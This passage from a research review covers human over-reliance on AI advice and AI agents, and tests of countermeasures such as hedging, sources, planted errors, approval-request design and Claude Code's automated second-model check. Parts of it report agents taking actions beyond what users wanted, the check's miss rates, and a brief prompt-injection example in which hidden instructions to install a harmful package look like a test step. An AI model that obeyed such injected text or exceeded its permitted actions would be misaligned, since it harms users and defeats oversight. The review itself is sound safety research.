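Drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control levelled off after five drives, or 3.5 hours, whereas Claude Code users' reliance on auto-approve kept growing over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, so a typical user passes 3.5 hours on the first working day. People seem to come to rely on agents far more slowly than drivers come to trust adaptive cruise control.

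But using auto-approve is a form of reliance, and a user's trust may level off long before they change the setting. The first figure also covers users with up to 50 sessions, so it would not show a jump in the first five. People's attention to individual requests may fade much faster than their settings change. If the paid testers' results reflect a real decline, that decline took about 50 requests, which a busy user could reach in a day.

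Later logs will be hard to compare with these because, in August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Many new users will therefore start with an agent that rarely asks them for permission, and a high rate of automatic approval will no longer show that they chose it.

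## Measures that reduce over-reliance on AI, and their measured effects

Making people more suspicious of an AI system is easy, but it can leave them worse off. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and its user accepts 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 855 of the 900 right ones. After a stern warning, the user accepts only 60 wrong answers, but also only 810 right ones. The warning has prevented 20 errors but led the user to reject 45 more right answers. That may be a good trade if rejecting a right answer takes five minutes of extra work, and a bad one if it means a missed diagnosis. Experiments on over-reliance are therefore most useful when they report how often users accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

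### Stated uncertainty

People rely much more on answers that sound confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They relied on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, although the phrase expresses no particular confidence, so people apparently treat an answer without a hedge as fairly confident.

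Hedging improves decisions only if it falls mostly on wrong answers, because random hedging would make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested hedging with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers opened with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and got more questions right. They seem to have accepted fewer wrong answers, but still accepted some. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

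### Explanations and sources

Explanations and sources are meant to help people judge an answer for themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer. Half of these answers were wrong, and participants never learned which.

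| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 53 s |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 s |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 83 s |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 86 s |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so people accepted unexplained wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and added about half a minute to the time people took when the answer was wrong.

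The best design depends on how often the AI is right. When it was right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, people did best with sources alone and got 53% of questions right. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and left them closed. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Weaker sources can mislead, and may have misled the dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers when they thought a source supported the AI.

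Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, yet people still accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. For example, the explanation for the Brazil question included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

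The content of a summary of an agent's finished work seems to affect how many errors people find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge an agent's answers with three kinds of summary. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flow chart of the agent's process.

### Answering or waiting first

If people treat an explanation mainly as a sign that the AI is competent, they may need prompting to think about its content. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to prompt them. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.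 The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who first had to answer, wait or click. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so these requirements undid only part of the harm. Results for the three requirements did not differ significantly.

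Over all the questions, the pushes did not improve accuracy. People got 57% of ingredients right with them and 56% without. These averages imply that the pushes made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, with about 67% of those ingredients correct, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the pushes are most useful where following a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one.

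Participants rated the systems that pushed them to think as more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction scores are a poor guide to which design is safest. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

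### Help that adapts to trust

These pushes slow down every decision, including those where the user already doubts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (*Adjust for Trust*, 2025) intervened only when the user's trust was very high or very low. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 cases. For each one, they answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

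Without any intervention, doctors who disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses they had disagreed with, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a system that added reasons why its answer might be wrong when a user's trust rose above 8, and reasons in favour when trust fell below 5. The test used a real language model and two groups of 30 lay people. When trust was high, switches to wrong advice fell from 56% to 42%. When trust was low, rejections of right advice fell from 65% to 44%. In their other experiments, the same explanations helped less when people saw them on every question. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not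 help people who trusted it too little.

These comparisons cover only the moments when trust was extreme, and the intervention can change which users are included. If reasons for doubt lower most people's trust, those who still rate their trust above 8 are an unusual group. The method also depends on users rating their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, their estimates correlated only at about 0.5 with the ratings and identified extreme trust poorly. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much better at the task than its user.

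### Planted errors

Users learn almost nothing about rare failures from a long run of good results, but deliberate errors during training can give them that experience. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough.

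Airports use a permanent version of this. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and reveals the test after the screener has responded. This makes threats more common on the screen than they are in luggage, which should help screeners spot them because people tend to miss rare targets.

In the closest trial with AI users, a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught more hidden errors after feedback on their first programs, though practice may explain part of the increase. Each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether being tested makes people more watchful.

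A planted error has to be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the command shown never ran it. A false figure in a draft report is harder to contain, because a reviewer who misses it may paste it into an email before anyone reveals the test. An employer would have to hold the draft back until the review was over and then remove the error.

Planted errors also have to be credible. If planted errors are cruder than the AI's own, reviewers will learn to spot crude errors, and a high catch rate won't show whether reviewers catch subtle ones. An AI's past mistakes are probably the best source of realistic errors, but only the ones somebody noticed are available.

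Choosing how many errors to plant is also difficult. If an agent makes one error in 500 actions and its operator plants another in every 100, the reviewer sees six errors in 500 actions. The reviewer may then conclude that the agent is six times as error-prone as it is, and reject sound work. The operator can prevent this by revealing each test afterwards, but a reviewer who expects tests might let a real problem through, thinking it is another test. Planting very few errors gives only a rough estimate of how many the reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors could still be missing up to 26% of errors, by the same arithmetic as for ten correct answers.

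### Training and warnings

There is little evidence that training or warnings help AI users catch errors. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse with flawed advice, and many students followed a model's deceptive advice despite a warning, but neither experiment had a comparison group without the training or warning. In studies of medical diagnosis that Buçinca and colleagues cite, prompting doctors to think at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

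Some newer interventions reduce people's overall reliance on AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback encouraging people to reflect on their own thinking reduced how often they handed fraction problems to an assistant during practice. Another study reports that framing an AI with values reduced reliance on it in writing tasks (*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 2026). Both results concern how much people use an AI, and someone who uses it less may still believe everything it produces.

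The effort needed to correct AI errors may matter as much as awareness of them. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Making corrections easy might therefore reduce over-reliance more than adding a warning.

### Clearer and fewer approval requests

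An approval request can look harmless when the danger lies in what the agent did earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoice rows.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

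| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either design. The stated consequences were always correct, but the software that would have to produce them detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test.

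The clearer requests took twice as long to judge. Someone who answers 100 a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, so clearer requests are realistic only if there are fewer of them. Asking only before irreversible actions would reduce the number. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface were irreversible, which would mean 80 requests in 10,000 actions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should show whether an action can be undone and require a second confirmation if it can't, but their survey did not test whether this would help people catch errors.

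Another measure, letting users set rules in advance, backfired in Yan's experiment. Before supervising the simulated assistant, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Approval requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but these people blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who were asked about every action. Their total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower.

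Most of the unwanted actions went through because people approved them when asked. People who had set rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of the group later, without random assignment.

The timing of checks can save work too. If each step of an agent's task has a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance that the work is still correct is 77% after five steps and 36% after 20. An early check can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates where to put checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find a late error and redo the work. In its experiment with 48 people, well-placed checks cut task completion time by about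 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The calculation assumes that people notice an error when they check, but in an earlier trial with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 tasks.

### Agents that ask when unsure

An agent can also stop and ask when the task is unclear. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request.

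These logs don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments or whether its questions led people to catch more errors. An agent, like a car that announces its limits, can flag only the problems it detects. Users who get used to sensible questions may take silence to mean that all is well, just as some drivers waited for an order to take control.

### Automated checks

Software can review an agent's actions so that people have to decide on only a few. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can freely read files and edit those in the current project, because the user can review and reverse the edits. A second AI model checks riskier actions, such as running commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's comments, so those comments can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After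 three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

In an early evaluation on Anthropic's own data, this check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 include only actions that somebody had refused or flagged, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed. In most misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

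Most human review is not careful, though. Anthropic ran the automated check on the dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. The testers had refused 13.6% of the commands, and the check blocked 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Yan found no benefit from having a model approve harmless requests so that people could concentrate on the risky ones. The model automatically approved eight of 18 actions for 44 people. Seven of the ten remaining requests went beyond the task, and people approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% among people who had to answer all 18. A benefit could still appear over a working day, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

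Evidence from real use favours automated approval, but it is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

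Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison is more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Instructions to install a harmful package, for example, can look like an ordinary step in running tests. None of the 720 prompt injection attacks that Anthropic commissioned succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wants independent confirmation. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage even when both the person and the software miss the danger.

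### Effects and how long researchers followed them

Only the automated check has evidence from beyond a single session, and there Anthropic compared different sessions without following the same people over time.

| Measure | Best study | Sample | Effect | Duration tested | Followed beyond one session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Kim, Liao and colleagues | 404 | Less agreement with the AI, more correct answers | One session | No |
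| Explanations | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | 308 | Wrong answers accepted: 78% to 83%; right answers: 67% to 78% | 8 questions | No |
| Sources | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | 308 | Wrong answers accepted: 78% to 68%; right answers: 67% to 73% | 8 questions | No |
| Answering, waiting or clicking first | Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | Wrong advice followed: 64% to 48%; no gain overall | About 15 minutes | No |
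| Help that adapts to trust | Srinivasan and Thomason | 60 | Switches to wrong advice at high trust: 56% to 42% | 30 questions | No |
| Planted errors with feedback | Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Hidden errors caught: 28% to 51%, without a comparison group | 6 tasks | No |
| Training | Qazi and colleagues | 44 | Effect on errors caught not measured | One session after 20 hours of training | No |
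| Stating the consequence | Hossain and colleagues | 40 | Unsafe requests approved: 33% to 24%, uncertain | 12 requests | No |
| Rules set in advance | Yan | 69 | Unwanted actions blocked: 60% to 40% | 18 actions | No |
| Well-placed checks | *When Should Users Check?* | 48 | About 14% less time; effect on errors caught not measured | One session | No |
| Agents that ask | Anthropic | 500,000 sessions | Effect on errors caught not measured | Usage logs | No |
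| Automated check | Anthropic | 1,053 | Dangerous commands stopped: 14% by people, 89% by the check | One session, plus two months of flagged sessions | Partly |
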